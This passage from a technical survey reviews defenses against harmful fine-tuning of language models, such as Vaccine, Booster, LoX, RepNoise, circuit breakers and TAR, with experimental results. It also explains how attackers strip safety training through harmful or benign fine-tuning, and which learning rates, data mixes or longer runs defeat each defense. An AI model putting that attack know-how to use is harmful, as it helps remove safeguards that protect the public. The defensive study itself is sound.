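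The limit ρ trades off safety against performance on the customer's task. Values up to 1 had little effect. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%, and most of the accuracy loss came between 5 and 10. The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. When Huang and colleagues added random noise instead, they found no setting that beat the gradient-based version on both measures, and one setting cut accuracy to 73.8% while leaving the harmful score at 56.0.

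The second pass roughly doubles the alignment time. On an A100 GPU, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37, and memory use rose from 38.45 to 38.57 GB. A faster variant computes new perturbations only every 100 steps. It took 2% longer than ordinary alignment and scored 51.0, compared with 50.4 for the full method and 59.2 for ordinary alignment. A variant that computed them every 10,000 steps, in a run of about 20,000, scored 53.2. Either old perturbations protect nearly as well as new ones, or part of the difference is noise between runs.

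### Choosing which layers to perturb

Vaccine perturbs every layer, but Liu and colleagues found that perturbing the last layers of Llama-2-7B used extra memory and made the defense worse. They varied how many layers they perturbed, starting from the first. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 layers, and rose to 23.8 with all 32.

To find the useful layers without trying every combination, Liu and colleagues ran harmful prompts with harmful answers through the model and measured the gradient at each layer. A large gradient means a small change in that layer's embedding strongly affects how likely the harmful answer is. The last ten layers had much smaller gradients than the first twenty, which matches the direct test.

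Their method, T-Vaccine, gives each layer a sampling probability proportional to its gradient norm. At each step it draws a few layers, eight by default, perturbs and trains those, and freezes the others. It recomputes the probabilities at intervals as the model changes. T-Vaccine therefore needs some harmful answers, which Vaccine does not, but 200 were enough in these tests.

With 10% harmful data, T-Vaccine lowered the harmful score to 15.0, from 23.8 with Vaccine. Its SST2 accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.0% for Vaccine and 95.0% for ordinary alignment. Memory use fell from 34.25 to 23.45 GB because T-Vaccine doesn't store activations and gradients for frozen layers. This is just low enough to align a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. Sampling five layers saved a little more memory but raised the harmful score to 20.4, while sampling 17 took 30.0 GB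 and lowered the score only to 14.2.

The gain from T-Vaccine depends on the model. On Qwen2-7B, the harmful score under the same attack was 2.6 with ordinary alignment and 2.4 with T-Vaccine. On Gemma-2-2B, T-Vaccine reduced the score from 68.3 to 25.6, but accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 90.2%.

### Limiting the progress of a harmful step

Booster applies the same idea to the weights. Each step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely, which Huang and colleagues call a harmful perturbation. When they fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone, its loss on harmful answers fell quickly, even on harmful examples outside the training set. Fine-tuning on SST2 alone raised that loss slightly. They therefore looked for weights from which a harmful step would lower the loss on harmful answers only a little.

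Let f(w) be the loss on safe answers and h(w) the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α · ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

The second h is the harmful loss after one simulated harmful training step of length α. The bracket is therefore the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily the developer penalizes this reduction. The defaults are α = 0.1 and λ = 5.

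For a short step, the drop in harmful loss is approximately α times the norm of the harmful gradient. If that norm is 4, a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.4, and the penalty is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If training brings the norm down to 1, the drop is about 0.1 and the penalty 0.5. In effect, Booster moves the model to a place where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so an attacker's first steps reduce it only slightly.

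The penalty doesn't require the harmful loss to be high. The Booster model began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinarily aligned model, but its loss then fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues had first tried to raise the harmful loss after the simulated step, which is close to what Tamirisa and colleagues do, but the loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt.

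The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Huang and colleagues leave them out, an approximation common in meta-learning. The update needs three gradients, each from its own forward and backward pass: one on safe answers at the current weights, one on harmful answers at the current weights, and one on the same harmful answers after the simulated step. The program subtracts the third from the second, multiplies the difference by λ, and adds the result to the first.

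The experiments used 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful examples for alignment, followed by fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 examples.

| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

With the default 10% harmful data, Booster reduced the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3, while SST2 accuracy barely changed, from 93.1% to 93.2%. With no harmful data, accuracy was 92.9% with Booster and 81.5% without it. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment overfits, so that the model refuses even harmless requests, and that the penalty happens to prevent this. Booster also reduced the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B.

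Booster's protection weakens with more training. When 10% of the uploaded examples were harmful, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.3% after training on 1,000 examples to 33.6% after 2,000 and 50.9% after 2,500, only 250 of which were harmful. Ordinary alignment reached 75.3% with 2,500 examples, so Booster still helped. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Booster reduced the share only from 40.7% to 36.7%, possibly because the provider made 100 passes over that data instead of 20.

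Booster also needs careful tuning, because a bad setting can be worse than no defense. The harmful score was 31.8 with the penalty switched off, but 72.4 with α at 0.5 and 77.2 with λ at 100. The score also depends on the number of harmful examples used in alignment. It was 5.1 with 50 examples and 54.0 with 20. A developer can catch such failures by simulating an attack before release, provided that the simulation resembles the real attack. It did in these experiments, because the defender's and the attacker's harmful examples came from the same distribution, which is the easier, in-domain case of the generalization condition.

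Alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours without it, and peak memory rose from 49.3 to 57.9 GB. Each customer's fine-tuning run took the same time with or without Booster. The Vaccine and Booster experiments measured capability only on the customer's task and did not include a broad test such as MMLU, so a loss of general knowledge could have gone unnoticed.

### Combining the methods

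Since Vaccine perturbs embeddings and Booster perturbs weights, a developer can use both in one training run. Huang and colleagues tested this combination with only 500 safety examples. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, it lowered the harmful score from Booster's 45.1 to 41.2 and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.4%, and it required a fourth pass per step. Combining Booster with Lisa lowered the harmful score more, from 9.5 to 2.0 on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, but accuracy fell from 18.1% to 13.6%. However, Lisa only works when the provider runs the fine-tuning.

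In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) returned to the combination of Vaccine and Booster and asked whether the two methods protect different things. Their VaccineBooster also takes about four passes per step. It gives every attention layer a perturbation of norm ρ, whereas the original Vaccine shares ρ among the layers. In the two-layer example, both perturbations would have norm 10, rather than 6 and 8. Across 32 layers, the total norm is about 5.7 times ρ, so values of ρ from the two papers are not comparable.

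Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with each method and then attacked it with one training pass over 500 examples, all harmful. They gave each model ten harmful prompts and recorded how many it refused and its score from OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer.

| Method | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack | Moderation score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
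| Booster only | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which perturbing embeddings makes the content less harmful and perturbing weights preserves refusals. Increasing ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, which supports the claim about embeddings. The evidence for the claim about weights is the difference between five refusals and two, which they say is not statistically significant. When they ran the same VaccineBooster configuration again, the model refused four prompts instead of two.

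Another reason to doubt the comparison is that Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than Booster's original default. In the original experiments, lowering λ to 0.1 already removed most of the benefit, giving a harmful score of 25.6. The Booster-only model may therefore have had little more protection than ordinary alignment provides, and the experiment included no undefended model for comparison. It also did not measure task accuracy, so how much the hybrid reduces capability remains unknown.

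### Amplifying the safety update after training

Vaccine and Booster both have to run during alignment, so they don't help a developer who has already completed an expensive alignment run. *LoX* (low-rank extrapolation; Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) strengthens a finished model without any training. It uses the weights of the base model and of the same model after alignment. The difference between them, ΔW, is everything that alignment changed.

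Singular value decomposition splits each matrix in ΔW into a sum of rank-one matrices, or directions, ordered from largest to smallest. Perin and colleagues found that a handful of these directions account for most of the safety. Adding back only the top six, out of as many as 4,096 per matrix, restored the refusals of their main Llama-2-7B model, and three were enough for their other models. Before fine-tuning on GSM8K, the ten largest directions accounted for 39% of the size of the alignment update. Afterwards, they accounted for 22% of the total change from the base model. Some of that drop occurs because any weight change in other directions lowers the share, but models that kept a larger share also kept more of their safety.

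LoX makes the important part larger, so that fine-tuning has more to wear down:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · ΔW_k

Here ΔW_k is the sum of the k largest pieces. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six largest pieces grow to 2.25 times their original size and the rest of the update stays the same. Perin and colleagues choose the smallest k that brings the attack success rate within one percentage point of the aligned model's.

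They tested a Llama-2-7B model aligned on 65,600 preference examples, with 100 harmful requests and GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX | Attack success with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 obedience examples | 84.3% | 42.3% |

GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. The last row is an average over three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%, so LoX is unreliable against that attack. On a model aligned with only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the attack success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral-7B, it helped greatly against the obedience examples, but only lowered the rate from 69% to 66% against Alpaca.

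Perin and colleagues give no running time, but LoX needs only a decomposition of each weight matrix and a few safety tests to choose k. The bigger drawback is reduced capability. Before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, along with its scores for factuality and depth. With α at 1.5, the model began to produce nonsense. Amplifying the whole update instead of the top six pieces reduced helpfulness further, to 1.53 at α = 1.25.

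### From a service user to an attacker with the weights

Unlike a constrained loss, all of these methods still have an effect after someone downloads the weights. But most of the tests hold fixed the things that an attacker with the weights could choose.

In the Vaccine experiments, for example, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned at a low learning rate because a higher one made the harmful data more damaging without improving accuracy on the customer's task. A provider can therefore use a low rate to improve safety without losing accuracy, but someone training a downloaded model has no reason to do so.

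The share of harmful data also depends on the attacker. Someone using a fine-tuning service has to mix in mostly benign examples to get past the provider's filters, while an attacker with the weights can leave them out. The main Vaccine and Booster experiments used at most 20% harmful data. Liu and colleagues tested up to 40%, where T-Vaccine's harmful score reached 48.3, compared with 79.2 for ordinary alignment. Akram and colleagues used only harmful data in their attack, and a single pass over 500 examples removed at least half of the refusals under every method.

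Vaccine prepares the model for drift of a limited size, and Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so a long enough attack can move the model beyond either region. Booster's decline between 1,000 and 2,500 examples suggests that this does not take long. These methods therefore offer weak resistance at best, and nobody has shown that they raise the number of training steps needed beyond what someone with a rented GPU can afford.

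Perin and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who hold the weights, and they tested LoX under higher learning rates and six passes over the data. On Dolly, the most helpful model with LoX had an attack success rate of 33%, compared with 60% for the most helpful one without it. On GSM8K at the highest learning rate, the model with LoX matched the undefended model after the first and sixth passes and did worse after the second. But these attacks used benign datasets, which an attacker seeking harmful answers would have little reason to choose. In TamperBench, which includes Booster and T-Vaccine, Hossain and colleagues let the attacker choose both the data and the training settings.

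## Removing harmful information from internal representations: RepNoise

Unlike Vaccine and Booster, which make a model's safe behavior harder to disturb, RepNoise (short for representation noising) tries to remove the internal features that harmful answers depend on. Li and colleagues list this as a separate way to immunize a model before fine-tuning. Representations are the activations that a model's layers produce as they process text, and RepNoise trains the activations for harmful text to resemble random noise.

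Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise for the open-weight setting. They assume a stronger attacker than the Vaccine and Booster experiments do. This attacker has the weights, fine-tunes only on harmful data, and chooses the number of examples and the learning rate. But they assume that the defender has harmful examples from the same distribution as the attacker's.

### What ordinary safety training leaves in place

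Refusal training lowers a loss measured at the model's output. A small change that steers harmful requests toward a refusal is enough to lower this loss, and little gradient then remains to alter the layers that encode harmful text. Rosati and colleagues cite the probing studies in which safety training displaced harmful capabilities without replacing them, as well as a study that traced safety behavior to a small share of the weights.

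They also tested the idea with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's average activations whether a question-and-answer pair is harmful. Harmful fine-tuning did not make the probe more accurate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the attack seems to use information about harm that the safety-trained model already contained, rather than teach it anything new.

### The three loss terms

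RepNoise trains on pairs, in which the same harmful question appears once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. It minimizes

stability + a · noise − b · log(ascent)

The stability term is the ordinary next-token loss on the safe answers, and it preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the loss on the harmful answers, which the formula subtracts so that training makes those answers less likely. The noise term measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from Gaussian noise. The coefficients a and b weight the last two terms.

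RepNoise computes the noise and ascent terms at every layer and averages each across layers. Normally, only the last layer's activations pass through the output matrix that turns them into token probabilities. For the ascent term, RepNoise applies this matrix to every layer, so that harmful text becomes hard to predict at any depth. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating, because the gradient of log(ascent) is the ordinary gradient divided by the loss, which weakens it as the harmful loss grows. Both terms leave out the question, which the two answers share, because the model still has to understand a harmful request to refuse it.

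The theory behind the noise term uses the KL divergence between the activations and Gaussian noise. Computing this would require the full distribution of harmful activations, and the defender has only samples. RepNoise therefore uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 · average k(x, z)

Here x and x′ are harmful activations, z and z′ are random noise samples, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 with distance. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 among the activations, 0.3 among the noise samples and 0.1 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.9 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the activations had the same distribution as the noise, all three averages would be 0.3 and MMD² would be zero.

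### The information-theoretic argument

Rosati and colleagues start from an existing model of how likely training is to move a network from its initial weights to weights that perform well on a new task. This probability depends on the difference in loss between the two sets of weights and the size of the gradients along the paths between them. In an attack, the new task is producing harmful text, and the defender controls only the initial weights.

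The rest of the argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Raising the loss on harmful answers widens the gap and reduces the information that the activations carry about those answers. However, the earlier layers can still carry information about the harmful text they receive, and an attacker can retrain the model to use it. The noise term is meant to remove this information too. The output depends on the input only through the activations, so it cannot contain more information about the input than they do. If the activations had the same Gaussian distribution for every harmful text, they would contain no information about which text the model received, and neither would the output.

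The proof by Rosati and colleagues relies on several approximations. They drop the terms for the randomness of training and for the divergence of the gradients, and concede that the second could matter a great deal. They also assume that a higher loss means larger gradients, although a loss can be high and nearly flat. They then assume that large gradients make the harmful weights harder to reach, whereas Booster relies on small harmful gradients to slow the attacker.

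Replacing KL divergence with MMD weakens the argument further. The KL version compares the distribution for each input with noise, but MMD compares the pooled activations of many inputs with noise. The pooled activations could look Gaussian even if each harmful text always produced its own distinct activation, which would still identify the text perfectly. The theory therefore motivates the loss but does not guarantee that training removes the information, so the case for RepNoise depends on its experiments.

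### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

In the main attacks, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁵ or 8 × 10⁻⁵. They then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of the model's answers to unseen questions from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest learning rates.

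| Defense | Before attack | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Added safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 10) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
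| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

After the strongest of these attacks, the RepNoise model scored 0.12, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. The RepNoise model's highest score in any of the six attacks was 0.13. Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack, which fits its intended use with customers whose data is mostly benign. The model trained on 10,000 more refusals gained no protection, and after the weakest attack it scored higher than the undefended model.

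Security Vectors requires the defender to control the fine-tuning. During training, the defender attaches a frozen LoRA module that already produces harmful answers, so the loss on harmful data starts low and the model has little left to learn. Even with this control, the defense failed at the highest learning rate tested.

RepNoise needs both of its added terms. Without the noise term, its score was 0.08 after the weakest attack but 0.71 after the strongest. Without the ascent term, the score was 0.77 even after the weakest attack, worse than with no defense.

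A GPT-4o-mini judge supported the classifier's results. After the strongest attack, it rated the undefended model's answers 4.27 on a five-point scale and the RepNoise model's answers 1.81. RepNoise also worked on a second task, in which the attacker trained the model to continue toxic text with four passes over 351 examples. At the highest learning rate, toxicity reached 0.71 without a defense, 0.72 with Vaccine and 0.07 with RepNoise.

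Rosati and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat and four Qwen 1.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With RepNoise, no attacked model scored above 0.12, while the undefended models scored 0.50 to 0.79. But the lowest scores often came from models whose output had become repetitive nonsense. Such models are still useless to the attacker, but a low score alone doesn't show that a model kept refusing. RepNoise also depends on earlier safety training. It lowered the score of the base Llama-2-7B, which has had no such training, from 0.58 to 0.08, but training on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63.

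### Effects on harmless use

RepNoise did well on standard tests of the stability condition. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and none of the seven benchmarks changed by more than two points. It did worse on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The model fully answered 71% of these, down from 88%, and partial refusals rose from 4% to 17%. This may be because the stability term used safe answers to harmful questions rather than ordinary instructions.

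To test trainability, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on five tasks that involve turning text into structured data, such as extracting a game's genre and release year from a description. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.01.

They then attacked these fine-tuned models with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. The RepNoise models fine-tuned on four of the tasks scored at most 0.08. The one fine-tuned on the fifth task, which used news text, scored 0.27, so some harmless fine-tuning may weaken the defense.

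Results on the benign attacks from 2023 were mixed, although Rosati and colleagues describe them as successes. After training on the ten obedience examples, a RepNoise model scored 3.4 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model. After training on Alpaca, it scored 2.13, slightly worse than the undefended model's 1.68. Both tests used different RepNoise settings from the main experiments.

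### Unseen examples and unseen domains

In the main BeaverTails and toxicity experiments, the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, which is the best possible case for the defender, but RepNoise's success did not depend on this overlap. When the defender and the attacker trained on separate halves of 10,000 BeaverTails examples, the score at the highest learning rate was 0.10 with RepNoise and 0.74 without it. RepNoise also worked when the defender left out a whole category of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, and the attacker trained on that category. With 1,000 examples of the missing category, no score exceeded 0.14.

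All of that data still came from BeaverTails. When the defender used BeaverTails and the attacker used the toxic-text data, the weakest attack raised toxicity to 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. When the datasets were swapped, RepNoise stopped the weakest attack but scored 0.64 at the highest learning rate.

Even a small shift in the attack data can break the defense. Rosati and colleagues trained a RepNoise model on BeaverTails, then attacked it with 100 of the 330 harmful questions that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023. Like BeaverTails, this set pairs harmful questions with answers, but its source and format differ. The attack raised the score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples raised it only to 0.06. Adding the other 230 questions to the defense's training data lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.01. RepNoise therefore meets the generalization condition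 for immunization within a domain, but not reliably beyond it.

### Evidence that depth matters

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's resistance to how deep in the model its changes reach. Training with only the ascent and stability terms changed the last layers most and reduced the probability of harmful text mainly there. RepNoise spread both effects more evenly across the layers. To test whether this mattered, they froze groups of layers (numbered 0 to 31) during the defense and then attacked the model.

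| Layers frozen during the defense | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the early layers removed all protection, so RepNoise depends on changing them. The results for the later layers are harder to interpret. Freezing the last layer alone gave 0.67 in one attack, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last one, gave 0.13. Variation between training runs may explain the difference.

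The evidence that RepNoise removes information is weaker. An early version made the linear probe less accurate, but it used a weight of 4, while the final version uses 0.001. With the final version, the probe's average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of settings, a model with the weight at 4 scored 0.65 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the final version. The setting that removed more information about harm therefore seems to have protected the model less. A probe only tests whether activations distinguish harmful text from safe text, and writing harmful answers requires much more. Even so, RepNoise may work mainly by making harmful text hard to produce from the early layers onward, rather than by erasing what the model represents about harm.

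### Sensitivity and compute

Stronger fine-tuning defeats RepNoise even when the data comes from the expected distribution. Raising the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples gave a score of 0.74. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, a second pass over the same data was enough. Rates above 8 × 10⁻⁴ ruined the model's text, but an attacker who tried a few settings would find one that works. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and say RepNoise is not yet a comprehensive defense. Independent researchers later broke it in other ways.

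The defender also has to find settings that work. In the following tests, each defense faced the strongest of the main attacks:

- Doubling the defense's learning rate raised the score from 0.12 to 0.74.
- Running the defense for two passes instead of one raised it to 0.78.
- Using 1,000 defense examples instead of 10,000 raised it to 0.73.
- Changing only the random seed from 42 to 7 raised it to 0.75.

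The paper reports averages over test questions but not over seeds, so its main table shows the results of one successful run. Another developer could follow the same method and get a model with little resistance.

One defense run took 1 hour and 52 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or about 7.5 GPU-hours, while the 10,000-example attack took 26 minutes. Most of the extra time went to computing the ascent term layer by layer. The defense's peak memory was 26.4 GB per GPU, compared with 20.8 GB for the attack. Finding good settings takes more compute than a single run, since Rosati and colleagues searched over 30 combinations of learning rate and loss weight for each additional model. A developer also has to collect harmful questions with both a harmful and a safe answer, because the defense was more fragile without such pairs.

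### Moving harmful activations elsewhere

Like RepNoise, representation rerouting trains on a model's activations, but it moves the harmful ones in a new direction instead of turning them into noise. Zou, Phan and colleagues developed it mainly to defend against adversarial prompts (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024). They used the name "circuit breakers" because the method is meant to interrupt the model when it starts to produce harmful text, usually by making its output incoherent.

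The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations with those of the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes it down to 0 but not below. On harmless text, a second loss penalizes the distance between old and new activations. The rerouting loss has nearly all the weight early in training, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. A safety-trained model would normally refuse harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues leave out the request and train on the harmful answer alone to produce the activations they want to change.

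Rerouting takes far less compute than RepNoise. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA modules for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100. MMLU accuracy fell from 65.6% to 65.0%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The average attack success rate across their tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Some attacks used access to the model's internals, for example to optimize its input embeddings or add a vector to its activations, but none changed its weights.

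Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends this approach. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, argue that rerouting says where harmful activations should not be, but not where they should go. Their method also draws harmful activations together, so that the model can't give detailed answers to different harmful requests, and pushes harmless ones away from that cluster. The loss for a harmful example is

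max(0, d(new, center) − d(new, old) + m)

Here d is a distance, "center" is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch, and m is a margin. With the margin of 1,500 that Simko and colleagues use, the loss reaches zero only when a harmful activation is at least 1,500 units closer to the center than to its old position. A similar loss keeps each harmless activation closer to its old position than to the harmful center, and a third term preserves the model's output probabilities on harmless text. If the loss did not pull harmful activations toward the center or separate harmless activations from harmful ones, it would be close to the loss used in rerouting.

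In a stronger version, a small module inserted between two layers learns to make the model produce harmful answers, and the defense trains the model against the resulting activations. This version took up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU for Llama-3-8B and lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.7% to 63.4%. It outperformed rerouting against embedding attacks, but Simko and colleagues also designed and tested it for attacks that leave the weights fixed.

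Neither loss requires removing the harmful information. A rotation can make every activation orthogonal to its old direction while preserving everything it encodes, so the rerouting loss can reach zero without removing any information. Someone with the weights could then train the model to use the rotated activations or rotate them back. CRL's clustering may discard more detail, but its loss depends only on relative distances, so differences within the cluster can survive. RepNoise is designed to remove the information, although its MMD term doesn't guarantee removal either. None of the three methods simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during defense training.

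## Training against simulated attacks: TAR

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated attacks. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how dangerous the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. This structure comes from meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after further training. The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the update to the original weights is the outer loop. Booster is similar but simulates one attack step, while TAR simulates 64.

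Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR for open-weight models, against an attacker who can train for only a limited number of steps, such as 500. The defender needs examples of the hazardous text that an attacker might use.

### Self-destructing models and SOPHON

Meta-learning usually prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used it for the opposite purpose. They wanted a pretrained model to give an attacker no head start on a harmful task, and measured the head start as

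best accuracy from the pretrained model − best accuracy from a randomly initialized model

In both cases the attacker has the same number of examples and the same budget for trying out training settings. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs K steps of simulated fine-tuning on the harmful task. It then updates the original weights to minimize

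loss on the desired task − average harmful loss over the K steps

MLAC also trains the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate to make the attack more effective. When a task has only two possible answers, the defender could produce a very high loss by making the model always pick the wrong one, but an attacker could undo this by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs optimally before the defender measures the loss.

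Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a dataset of professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify each person's profession but not their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a random model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

After 50,000 outer-loop steps of defense training, the attacker tried 50 combinations of settings. At every dataset size, the defended model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a random model. Sixteen inner-loop steps were enough, although the attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. Without the inner loop or rescaling, MLAC reduces to an older method for erasing information from representations, and that method gave no visible protection against fine-tuning.

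The defended model still identified professions well, but the defense had trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left open whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks. They studied how much data an attacker needs rather than how much compute, and they assumed the defender knows the harmful task in advance.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang et al., 2024) applied a similar approach to image classifiers and image generators. It alternates between updates that increase the model's error on a restricted task after simulated fine-tuning and updates that preserve its performance on the original task. The simulated attacks run for 50 steps, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and several batch sizes.

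Deng and colleagues also explained why a defender shouldn't simply maximize cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, and its gradient with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. As the defender pushes p down from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient grows from 0.5 to 0.99, so the updates get larger when they should be getting smaller. SOPHON can instead minimize −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p and shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. It can also train the model toward equal probabilities for all classes, in which case the gradient falls to zero when the probabilities are equal.

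In the main classification test, the attacker fine-tuned a model for 5,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. An undefended model reached an accuracy of 84.8%, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the SOPHON model reached 15.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The defense lowered the model's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. Training the defense took 800 rounds on three A100 GPUs. With one simulated attack per GPU in each round, this comes to about 120,000 attack steps, on models much smaller than today's language models.

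Neither method carried over easily to large language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to restrict biosecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SOPHON version had a retain accuracy of 27.2%, barely above guessing. The MLAC version's retain accuracy was 49.1%, but attacks raised its forget accuracy from 31.2% to 50.6%. Tamirisa and colleagues tuned both as competitors to their own method, so better settings may exist.

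### How TAR works

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, though that safeguard doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a safeguard they call random mapping. It gives each token a fixed random vector and trains the activations for hazardous text to align with those vectors at every layer. An ordinary next-token loss on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities.

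Each outer-loop step then has four parts:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, using one of several simulated attacks.
2. At several points during the attack, measure a tamper-resistance loss on held-out examples and compute its gradient at the copy's weights.
3. Average these gradients and combine them with the gradient of a retain loss, computed at the original weights.
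4. Use the result to update the original weights, and discard the copy.

In full, TAR minimizes

λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is the next-token loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's hidden states on that text and the starting model's. In the knowledge experiments, λ_retain is 1, and λ_TR is 3 for chemical security and 4 for the other two domains.

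Computing the exact gradient of the first term requires tracking how a small change in θ alters the whole attack. In one dimension, an attack step with learning rate η takes the weight from w to w − ηh′(w), where h is the attacker's loss. The step therefore multiplies a small change in w by 1 − ηh″(w). Over 64 steps these factors multiply together, and in a real model each factor is an enormous matrix built from second derivatives.

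Like Booster, TAR leaves out the second derivatives. It treats the attacked weights as θ + δ, with the displacement δ held constant, so the defender can apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights. In the one-dimensional case, this replaces the product of the 64 factors with 1. That would be a close approximation if each factor were 0.999, which gives a true product of 0.94, but a poor one if each were 0.98, which gives 0.27. The main reason to use the approximation with TAR is therefore that it worked in the experiments.

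### Why maximizing entropy worked

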